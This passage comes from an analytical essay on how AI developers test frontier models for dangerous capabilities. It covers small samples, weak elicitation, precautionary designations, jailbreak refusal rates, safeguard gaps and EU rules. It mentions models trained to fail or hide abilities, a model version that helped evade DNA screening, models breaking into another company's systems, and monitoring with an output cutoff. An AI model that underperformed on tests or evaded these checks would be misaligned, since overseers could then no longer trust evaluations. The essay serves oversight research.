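| Virology questions with images | Multiple choice | At least the expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | 10 pathogens | All criteria met for all 10 | Met for 1 |
| RNA prediction and design | 1 task, 8 attempts, 1 million tokens each | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
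| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | 1,000 sequences, 8 attempts, 2 million tokens each | Better than a standard protein model | Exceeded |

The first three tests concern CB-1, and Anthropic treats the model as having reached that threshold. The last two concern CB-2. The model exceeded the mark on both of these tests (for RNA, the lower of two marks), but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

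Anthropic placed this model below the threshold because of how it read the results, not because a small sample hid the model's ability. It regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and relied on specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. The biologists gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4. Anthropic's stated reasons for its decision are that the model rarely had original ideas, made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented the literature and judged technical details poorly.

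These reasons are sensible, since a model can score well on short tasks without being able to design a weapon. But poor elicitation would probably produce the same weaknesses. The specialists generally used an earlier version of the model that had no safety training but still occasionally refused to help. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompting helped somewhat, but the model still lacked original ideas. In the RNA test, the model improved on every measure when it had eight earlier graded reports to learn from, twice the tokens and much more time.

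Anthropic does not say which ratings would have led to the opposite verdict, so Stein-Perlman's question about what would change a developer's mind is still unanswered. The margin may be small, since in the June 2026 card for the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Small samples do not always favor the developer. In one of the human exercises, failing to find a difference made the model look more dangerous. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic took this to mean that the model had largely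 closed the gap in expertise. With only five teams, a real gap would have been very hard to confirm. Even if the specialists' teams had come first and second, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in ten, because there are ten ways to place two teams among five ranks.

All five teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it helped them, although seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it. A human uplift trial would measure this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. The card gives no scores for a group working without Mythos 5.1.

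Such trials can also be too small to detect a real improvement. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model adds 15 points, a trial with 10 people in each group would detect the improvement only about half the time, compared with about 98 percent of the time for a trial with 50 in each group.

Anthropic has largely stopped relying on scored tasks to assess whether its models can automate AI research, because recent models had passed the best human results on many of them. It now relies on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of the speed of its research, many of which it redacts from its public risk report. Both may be better evidence than a saturated test, but outsiders cannot check them.

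Developers sometimes find that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High, the company's second-highest level, for both hacking and biological and chemical risk, but places them below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI later put Astra at Critical, its top level, for hacking, after first announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level.

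Wider reviews of published reports support the complaint about missing information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and finds that the reports remain limited in some areas. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

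### Thrift or strategy?

Independent testers such as AISI and METR have no models to sell, but their samples are also small, which suggests that much of the problem is unintentional. AISI's estimates for the longest hacking tasks are based on just six tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ. METR's estimates also depend on the method of analysis. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

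Good tasks are expensive because they need experts. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost about $2 million, and the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath took more than 60 mathematicians. Running a model is cheap by comparison. AISI's hacking runs averaged about $10 each at 50 million tokens, so running 200 tasks ten times each would cost around $20,000. At least at those prices, cost is a good explanation for a small number of tasks but a poor one for a small token budget.

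The need for secrecy explains other gaps. A developer has good reason not to publish a detailed test of how to make a pathogen, but this doesn't justify using few tasks or withholding the results from a trusted outside tester. Tight release schedules could explain why specialists test an early version of a model instead of the final one.

Several comparisons would help distinguish these explanations from strategy. A developer trying to save money would test hardest when a model might be close to a threshold, while one trying to stay below the threshold would test least at that point. Anthropic's policy of skipping expensive trials for less advanced models is consistent with saving money. It would also suggest strategy if a developer gave a model ten million tokens and many attempts on the coding tests it advertises, but one million tokens and a single attempt on hacking tests.

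Changes in how a developer tests its models or reports the results may also be a sign of strategy. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic once intended to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks and count one success as a pass, but later reported single attempts. Anthropic also said that, based on one biology test, it could no longer rule out danger from Claude Sonnet 3.7. It then reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, without repeating the warning. Both changes could also be the result of disorganization.

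The best evidence would come from outside testers who repeated developers' tests with strong elicitation on many models. If developers only lacked time or skill, the gap between their scores and the outside testers' scores should be about as large for models far below a threshold as for models just under it. A gap that widened near the threshold would be much harder to explain by a lack of time or skill.

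## What happens when an AI developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

When tests can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer can release it as if it were below the threshold, or treat it as having reached the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards until better tests show that it doesn't need them. The second option is called a precautionary designation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it at some thresholds. The uncertainty then counts against the developer, as it does against a supplier of machine parts under the addition rule.

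Take the earlier example of hacking tasks, in which a test had to prove that a model's success rate was above 50 percent. Under a precautionary rule, the developer can do without the safeguards only when the same kind of test shows a rate below 50 percent, which means at most 5 successes in 20 tasks or 87 in 200. The chances of avoiding the safeguards are:

| Independent tasks | True rate 60%, rule needs proof of a crossing | True rate 60%, precautionary rule | True rate 40%, precautionary rule |
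|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 50 | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 100 | 38% | under 0.1% | 62% |
| 200 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% |

The more dangerous model passes a 20-task test 87 percent of the time under the first rule and almost never under the second. The second rule also gives the developer of the weaker model a reason to pay for a 200-task test.

However, the reversal does not deal with weak elicitation. If poor prompting lowers the more dangerous model's success rate from 60 to 45 percent, its chance of avoiding the safeguards is about 6 percent with 20 tasks, 36 percent with 200 and over 99 percent with 2,000. A developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore switch from small tests to a large one with poor prompting.

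### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first assigned a model to a higher safety level as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As Anthropic described the policy at the time, a model needed the next level if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. All earlier models had used ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it against opportunistic theft. Claude Opus 4 was released under ASL-3, whose safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers other than national governments.

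The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that its next models might. It said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In the announcement it cited the pace of progress, not a particular test score. It did rule out a need for the level above ASL-3.

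The new safeguards against misuse centered on classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and searched past conversations for successful attacks.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Because a large model is a huge file, this limit slows down a thief trying to copy it and gives the security team time to notice. For example, copying a one-terabyte file at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours.

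Anthropic called all this proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But under the wording above, the policy seems to have required ASL-3, since the company had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. This matters because a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it likes. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, which is how a precautionary rule should work.

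OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can gather data, make spreadsheets and book travel for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. High is the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

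ChatGPT agent scored about the same on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, which the company had placed below High only months earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the higher classification less because the scores had changed than because it interpreted them more cautiously, although an agent that can use other software could also be more useful to an attacker than a chatbot with the same knowledge.

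Under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI does not release a model classified as High until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The case for releasing ChatGPT agent therefore rested on the safeguards, while OpenAI could argue that earlier models lacked the dangerous ability. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises the decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence, the extensive attacks by outside experts on the safeguards before release, and the monitoring that continued afterward.

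### From "treat" to "meet"

For GPT-5, OpenAI repeated the statement about definitive evidence almost word for word. In 2026 it was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High for biology and hacking, but by November it wrote in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold for biology (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The firmer wording does not seem to reflect a jump in ability. Mowshowitz, who reviews such cards regularly, notes that scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model for OpenAI, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. OpenAI may have decided that evidence from several generations of models was now enough, or it may have stopped drawing the distinction so carefully.

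The most recent positions of the two companies on some of their main thresholds are:

| Threshold | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Reached | Precaution from July 2025, "meet" for GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Reached | Precaution on August 7, 2026, positive finding on September 1 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra, not by GPT-6.2 Sol | Positive finding |
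| Anthropic, CB-1 (help with known weapons) | Treated as reached by Mythos 5.1 | Test scores and expert judgment |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (help with new weapons) | Judged not reached by Mythos 5.1 | Mainly specialists' ratings |

Anthropic has kept safeguards in place on its newer public model. The system automatically passes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, according to the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

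### How doubt about Astra became a finding

OpenAI's hacking threshold provides an example of a precautionary designation working as intended. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

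While it still could not rule out the dangerous capability, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated the test environments, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whatever the plans for release, while at the High level it mainly requires them before release.

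Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a positive finding. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and took full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

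Demonstrating a dangerous capability does not require a large sample. One working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce such an attack, although the threshold requires success against "many" systems. Proving that a model lacks the capability is much harder, because a model that fails 200 times might succeed with better tools.

Testers can rarely demonstrate that a model has a dangerous capability in biology, so doubts about it may last until a stronger model replaces it. A precautionary designation may therefore be the only one the model ever gets for biology, whereas for hacking it can be a temporary measure while testers look for proof.

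### Safeguards that do not wait for a test

In November 2026, OpenAI went further and applied some safeguards to every frontier model, whatever its test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out this approach and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

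During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model's good behavior alone. It trains frontier models without a connection to the internet and monitors everything they produce. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

A safeguard that applies to every model removes the reason to measure badly, because a developer can no longer avoid it with a low score. The fixed deduction for chimneys works similarly, since a noisier instrument does not change the amount an operator may subtract. The drawback is also similar, in that a fixed safeguard costs as much for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. A company will therefore accept it for every model only if it is fairly cheap or nearly every new model is dangerous enough to need it.

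The stage reviews still depend on evidence that OpenAI both produces and judges. An internal safety group, overseen by a board committee, may check the decisions. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and feedback. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer much earlier than a release decision does.

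### When does precaution reward better testing?

Under a precautionary rule, a better test is worth to the developer the cost of the safeguards multiplied by how much the test raises its chance of avoiding them. Suppose a developer thinks its model's true success rate on the hacking tasks is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent. A 20-task test gives it about a 6 percent chance of avoiding the safeguards, and a 200-task test about a 43 percent chance. If the safeguards cost $10 million, the extra 180 tasks are worth about $3.7 million. The developer should pay for these tasks if they cost $4,000 each, or about $700,000 in total. That price is roughly the cost per contract of the annotated legal dataset mentioned earlier.

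If the safeguards cost only $1 million, the same tasks are worth about $370,000, and the developer is better off accepting the designation. The developer breaks even when the safeguards cost a little under $2 million.

The value of testing also falls as models improve. If the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, the extra tasks are worth only about $720,000 even when the safeguards cost $10 million. A good result is useful only until the next, stronger model arrives. Much of the cost of safeguards comes at the start, in building classifiers and securing computers, so a company that has already paid it saves little by proving that one more model doesn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to implement ASL-3 when its latest model did not need it, because it expected that later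 ones might. That prudent decision also made it less expensive to apply the safeguards to Opus 4.

So a developer has good reason to stop measuring once its safeguards are in place. There are signs that developers limit their testing. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with the more capable Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This is sensible if the weaker model is weaker in every dangerous capability, but a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at one of them.

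Measurement has continued, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, as well as some exploratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that were new to Turner. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, and in the third, it runs part of a simulated laboratory. These tests provide little evidence about whether a model still belongs at High, but they could show how close it is to doing more of the research itself, and a developer that accepts one threshold still needs to know how far away the next one is.

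### The pressure at the next threshold

A model that crosses the next threshold usually needs more expensive safeguards, which makes both honest and misleading tests more valuable to its developer. If the model is really over the threshold, only a misleading test can help the developer avoid that expense.

Critical safeguards are expensive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and stopped some frontier training for two weeks after an earlier incident in which its models broke into another company's systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power during development at 20 percent. If that applied to an entire $1 billion computing budget for development, it would add $200 million, enough for 50,000 test tasks at the price above.

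OpenAI nevertheless declared that it could not rule out the Critical level, and later that Astra had reached it. This counts against the prediction that developers will deny a capability whenever the safeguards become expensive. But the evidence was clear in this case. After a perfect score and a working attack on a hardened browser, a denial would have been hard to defend, and outside testers might well have found the same ability after release.

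Anthropic's decision on CB-2 was closer, and it went the other way because the company gave the specialists' experience more weight than the automated tests. If the May 2025 standard of "sufficiently far below" applied to CB-2, the difficulty of the judgment would itself be a reason for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's reasons may still be right, and one case cannot establish a motive. A series of close cases that all came out below the more expensive threshold would be much better evidence about a developer's incentives than its handling of a clear crossing.

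OpenAI faces a similar question in biology, where it rates GPT-6.2 as High. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve Critical but is not confident that they don't. He says he would worry more if they were not already Critical for hacking. That is reasonable to the extent that the two designations share safeguards, such as protection against theft, but the hacking designation does not help with a biology question that gets past the classifiers.

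### Testing the safeguards instead

Once a developer relies on safeguards, the important measurement is how well they work, and the developer usually controls that test too. Testing a safeguard with weak attacks makes it look stronger than it is, just as weak elicitation makes a model look harmless.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The tests measured only the model's own refusals, and classifiers and account checks provide further protection. The prompts were also deliberately hard, so ordinary attackers might succeed less often.

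SecureBio, an outside tester, found a gap in the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It had early access to several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never at risk from this gap, but the second layer of protection had been much weaker than it should have been. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later. If the problem had taken longer to fix, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with a known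 weakness.

### Objections to precautionary designations

Critics can object that companies will overuse precautionary labels. If every new model is labeled High, the label no longer helps identify which models need the most attention, and the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions.

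Companies mainly address overblocking by making exceptions for people with a good reason to ask. Anthropic let some users work without the ASL-3 classifiers, and it now has verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences teams. A company that blocks too many customers also loses business, which partly corrects the problem. That commercial pressure does not help a small laboratory that lacks the time or standing to get verified, and it does not protect against a company blocking too little.

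A precautionary classification can also hide what the developer found. A government that learns only that a model is "treated as High" cannot tell whether the developer found a dangerous capability or merely failed to rule one out. It might warn hospitals in the first case and pay for better tests in the second.

This objection is the easiest to answer, because a developer can publish the reason along with the label, as Anthropic did for Opus 4 and OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. The change from "treat" to "meet" is useful only if OpenAI uses the two words for different situations.

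A more serious complaint is that companies rewrite thresholds as they reach them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, though the company said it had ruled out the need for that level. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The new version left open the possibility of releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

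Some revision of the thresholds is unavoidable because the people who wrote the first ones had never seen a model that came near them. Later versions can be more precise, and OpenAI's two conditions for Critical hacking ability are specific enough for an outsider to argue about. But if a company changes a threshold while testing a model close to it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has corrected a bad definition or avoided a burdensome one. Publishing the model's result under both versions would largely resolve this question.

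The last objection is that the rules are voluntary. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. A precautionary rule that restricts a company when there is doubt is weak if the company can also decide that there is no doubt. OpenAI can reply that it slowed work on Astra, at considerable cost, before any test had proved that a threshold was crossed. It has also published a governance framework that links its practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. According to the same document, some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The company remains free to change those practices.

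## Which remedies carry over to AI evaluation?

Regulators of chimney emissions, laboratories and carbon credits use six main remedies against bad measurement, and each has a counterpart for tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

| Remedy | AI counterpart | What it would prevent | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on uncertainty | Minimum number of independent tasks | Staying below a threshold because the test was small | Adding near-duplicates, or tasks no model can solve |
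| Minimum sensitivity | Minimum elicitation: tools, tokens, attempts, a version that does not refuse | Missing an ability that an attacker would find | Spending the required tokens on poor prompts |
| Mandated method | One common test, run the same way for every model | Choosing the test with the lowest score | Training the model to do badly on that test |
| Fixed default | A set number of points added to every score to allow for weak elicitation | Understating how much ability the test missed | Eliciting so badly that the allowance is too small |
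| Doubt counts against the claimant | Precautionary designation | Passing on inconclusive evidence | Retesting until the model passes, or running a large test with weak elicitation |
| Independent testing | An outside evaluator whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Lenient testing and interpretation | Withholding access, time or information |

Some of these remedies make others less necessary. If a precautionary rule counts uncertainty against the developer, a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards already has a reason to test on enough tasks. The regulator can then concentrate on elicitation, which the rule does not improve.

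The fixed default would work best if developers could replace it with an allowance based on evidence, as Schneider and colleagues proposed for forest credits. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate, the default allowance is 15 points, and a model scores 40. The regulator would treat the score as 55, which is over the threshold. If outside testers had repeatedly failed to raise this developer's scores by more than 5 points, the developer could use an allowance of 5 instead. The score would then count as 45, which is under the threshold, so good elicitation would save the developer money.

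### From a cap to a minimum sample

For a success rate near 50 percent, the expanded uncertainty of a score from n independent tasks is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). A cap on this uncertainty of 10 percentage points therefore requires at least 97 tasks, and a cap of 5 points requires at least 385. Such a cap may be too loose for a model near the threshold and needlessly strict for one far below it, so it is better to start from what the developer wants to prove.

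Suppose it wants to show that a model succeeds less than 50 percent of the time. The regulator accepts a 5 percent risk of clearing a model exactly at the threshold, and the developer wants a 90 percent chance of success if the true rate is 40 percent. The number of tasks is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the threshold, p₁ is the true rate, z₁ is 1.645 (for the 5 percent risk) and z₂ is 1.282 (for 90 percent power). The two terms on top are 0.822 and 0.628, which add up to 1.450. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 210.3, so the developer needs about 211 tasks, and the model passes if it solves no more than 93 of them.

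The next table gives the number for other true rates, with the cost at $4,000 a task, the price assumed earlier.

| True success rate | Tasks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | $92,000 |
| 30% | 53 | $212,000 |
| 40% | 211 | $844,000 |
| 45% | 853 | $3.4 million |
| 48% | 5,349 | $21 million |
| 49% | 21,406 | $86 million |

(For 20 and 30 percent, the table uses exact binomial probabilities, because the formula gives slightly too few tasks when the test is small.)

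Classifying a model half as far from the threshold takes roughly four times as many tasks, and no number of tasks is enough for a model exactly at the threshold. A minimum sample size therefore needs a second rule for models the test cannot classify, and a precautionary designation is the obvious candidate.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The developer would need about 750 tasks instead of 211 if they overlapped as much as Miller's translated math problems, and about 1,900 if they overlapped as much as the DROP questions. A regulator that counted only tasks would give developers an incentive to write many versions of each one.

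*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this kind of calculation before commissioning any evaluation. If the number of tasks is fixed, the same calculation in reverse gives the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect. A developer with only 53 tasks can expect to clear models at 30 percent or below but not a model at 40 percent. A regulator could require developers to publish the smallest detectable difference even if it set no minimum.

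### Where the analogy fails

A laboratory that measures stack gas can check its work against a reference method and a bottle of gas with a known concentration, but AI testers have neither. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation has little metrology, the science of measurement, and no general theory that sets standards for it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies containing 730 recommendations and found that the studies used "evaluation" in different senses. In some it meant a narrow protocol for measuring performance, and in others an assessment of risks to society.

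Several evaluators could test the same model, as the INERIS teams did with stack gas. The spread of their scores would show how much the scores depend on the tester. But if they all used weak elicitation, they would agree on a score that was too low. A partial substitute for the bottle of gas is a model that researchers have trained to hide an ability they have already measured. Testers who cannot recover that ability are using inadequate elicitation, but those who can might still miss an ability that is hidden in some other way or that needs better tools to find.

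The quantity being measured is also poorly defined. What "50 percent of hacking tasks" means depends entirely on the tasks, whereas ten milligrams of dust is the same amount at every plant. If 70 of the 211 tasks were impossible for any model, a model that solved 60 percent of the others would pass about 94 percent of the time. The sample-size formula would not reveal this. The regulator, or an evaluator it trusts, would have to inspect the tasks and confirm that skilled people can do them.

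Elicitation error is harder still to cap because nobody knows how large it can be. A stack laboratory can list its sources of error and estimate each one, although it may leave some out. In the examples described earlier, better elicitation added between 0.3 and 95 points, and nobody could have known how large each gain would be without trying the better methods.

Finally, publishing the tasks in an AI test can make the test less reliable, because the next model may learn the answers in training. Publishing the reference method for mercury has no such effect on the mercury in the water. Learning the answers usually raises scores, which would make a developer look worse on a dangerous-capability test. But a developer can also train a model to refuse or fail those particular tasks, and the low score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on others. Keeping the tasks secret avoids both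 problems but stops outsiders from checking them. Replacing all 211 tasks would cost $844,000 for each new generation of models.

### Minimum elicitation and a register of tests

A stopping rule would last longer as a minimum standard for elicitation than a fixed token budget, which would soon be out of date. Testers could keep doubling the budget until a doubling raised the score by less than, say, 2 percentage points. In hacking tests, where models were still improving at 50 million tokens, this might take them to 400 million. If a run costs $10 at 50 million tokens and the cost rises in proportion, running all 211 tasks once at 400 million would cost about $17,000, which is little compared with the cost of writing them. But 2 points is only about four tasks in 211, so testers would need repeated runs to distinguish a real gain from luck.

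A regulator could also base the standard on the attacker's abilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, but does not quantify those abilities. Its rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could use the same description for elicitation. A tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 hacking runs at 50 million tokens each.

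Without such a benchmark, a promise of strong elicitation is hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the provider promised to use fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering to avoid underestimating its models. The framework did not show that these efforts would match what real attackers could do.

A register of tests would address the other main weakness of a precautionary rule, which is that a developer can repeat a test until its model passes. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but a developer that ran ten independent test sets and reported only the best result would have a 40 percent chance. Retesting is more tempting for AI developers than for chimney operators because running a model is cheap once the tasks exist.

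*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government AI safety institutes host a secure register for human uplift trials. Researchers would submit their plans before collecting data, and independent experts would review the method. Restricted access would keep dangerous details from the public.

The same register could cover automated tests. Developers run these constantly during training, so filling in a form for each run would be impractical, but the testing software could log every run automatically. The log would have to include prompts and tools as well as scores, because a developer could otherwise try many setups and register only the one that performed worst. Logging would not stop a developer from practicing on similar tasks outside the register.

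### What the EU code requires

The Code's safety and security chapter contains versions of most of these remedies, but expresses them in words. It is voluntary. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The main terms on evaluation are:

| Subject | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
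|---|---|---|
| Rigor | Valid, reproducible tests, which developers may demonstrate with "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power | How many tasks, what confidence level, how much power |
| Elicitation | "At least a state-of-the-art level", matching likely attackers and expected uses | Token budgets, number of attempts, when to stop |
| Safety margin | An "appropriate" margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things | The size of the margin |
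| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example suitable for most tests | Whether a harder test needs more |
| Reporting | All relevant results, plus at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | What counts as relevant |
| Outside evaluators | Independent, qualified testers with adequate access, with two exceptions | Who pays them, and how many tests they repeat |

The safety margin is the Code's closest equivalent to the guard band in engineering. If the threshold is 50 percent and the model's true rate is 40 percent, a margin of 2 points would let the model pass a large enough test, while a margin of 20 points would rule out a pass however many tasks the developer used. The developer chooses the margin and might call either one appropriate, but has to justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

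Some of the reporting rules address complaints about published test results. A developer must explain how it elicited the model's abilities, compare the model's scores with human scores where those exist, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. The last requirement is close to Stein-Perlman's question about what would change a company's mind. However, the public may see only a summary.

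Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to reliably catch an occasional fault. If a software bug or a refusal spoiled 10 percent of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run 41 percent of the time, while 30 would include one 96 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a score is close to a threshold.

The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Taken literally, this requires a developer to define a higher tier once its model has reached the top one, as Astra has for hacking.

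Developers could game the exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. One exception applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty, but it chooses how much to allow. It could make this exception more likely to apply by offering terms that few evaluators would accept.

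The other exception covers a model "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A small benchmark makes this condition easier to meet. If the old model's true success rate is 50 percent and the new one's is 55, the new model will score no higher about a third of the time on a benchmark with 50 tasks, but only about 1 percent of the time on one with 1,000 tasks. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide" margin, which would counter the effect if they applied it strictly.

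Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation terms with what eight developers report. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. Such a comparison can show which methods a company used, but not whether it used them enough, because that would require a numerical standard.

### The Commission can run its own tests

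Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it does so. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

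The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). It can also make the developer switch off logging during the tests. This keeps the tasks secret, so they stay useful for longer and the developer cannot train a model to fail them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

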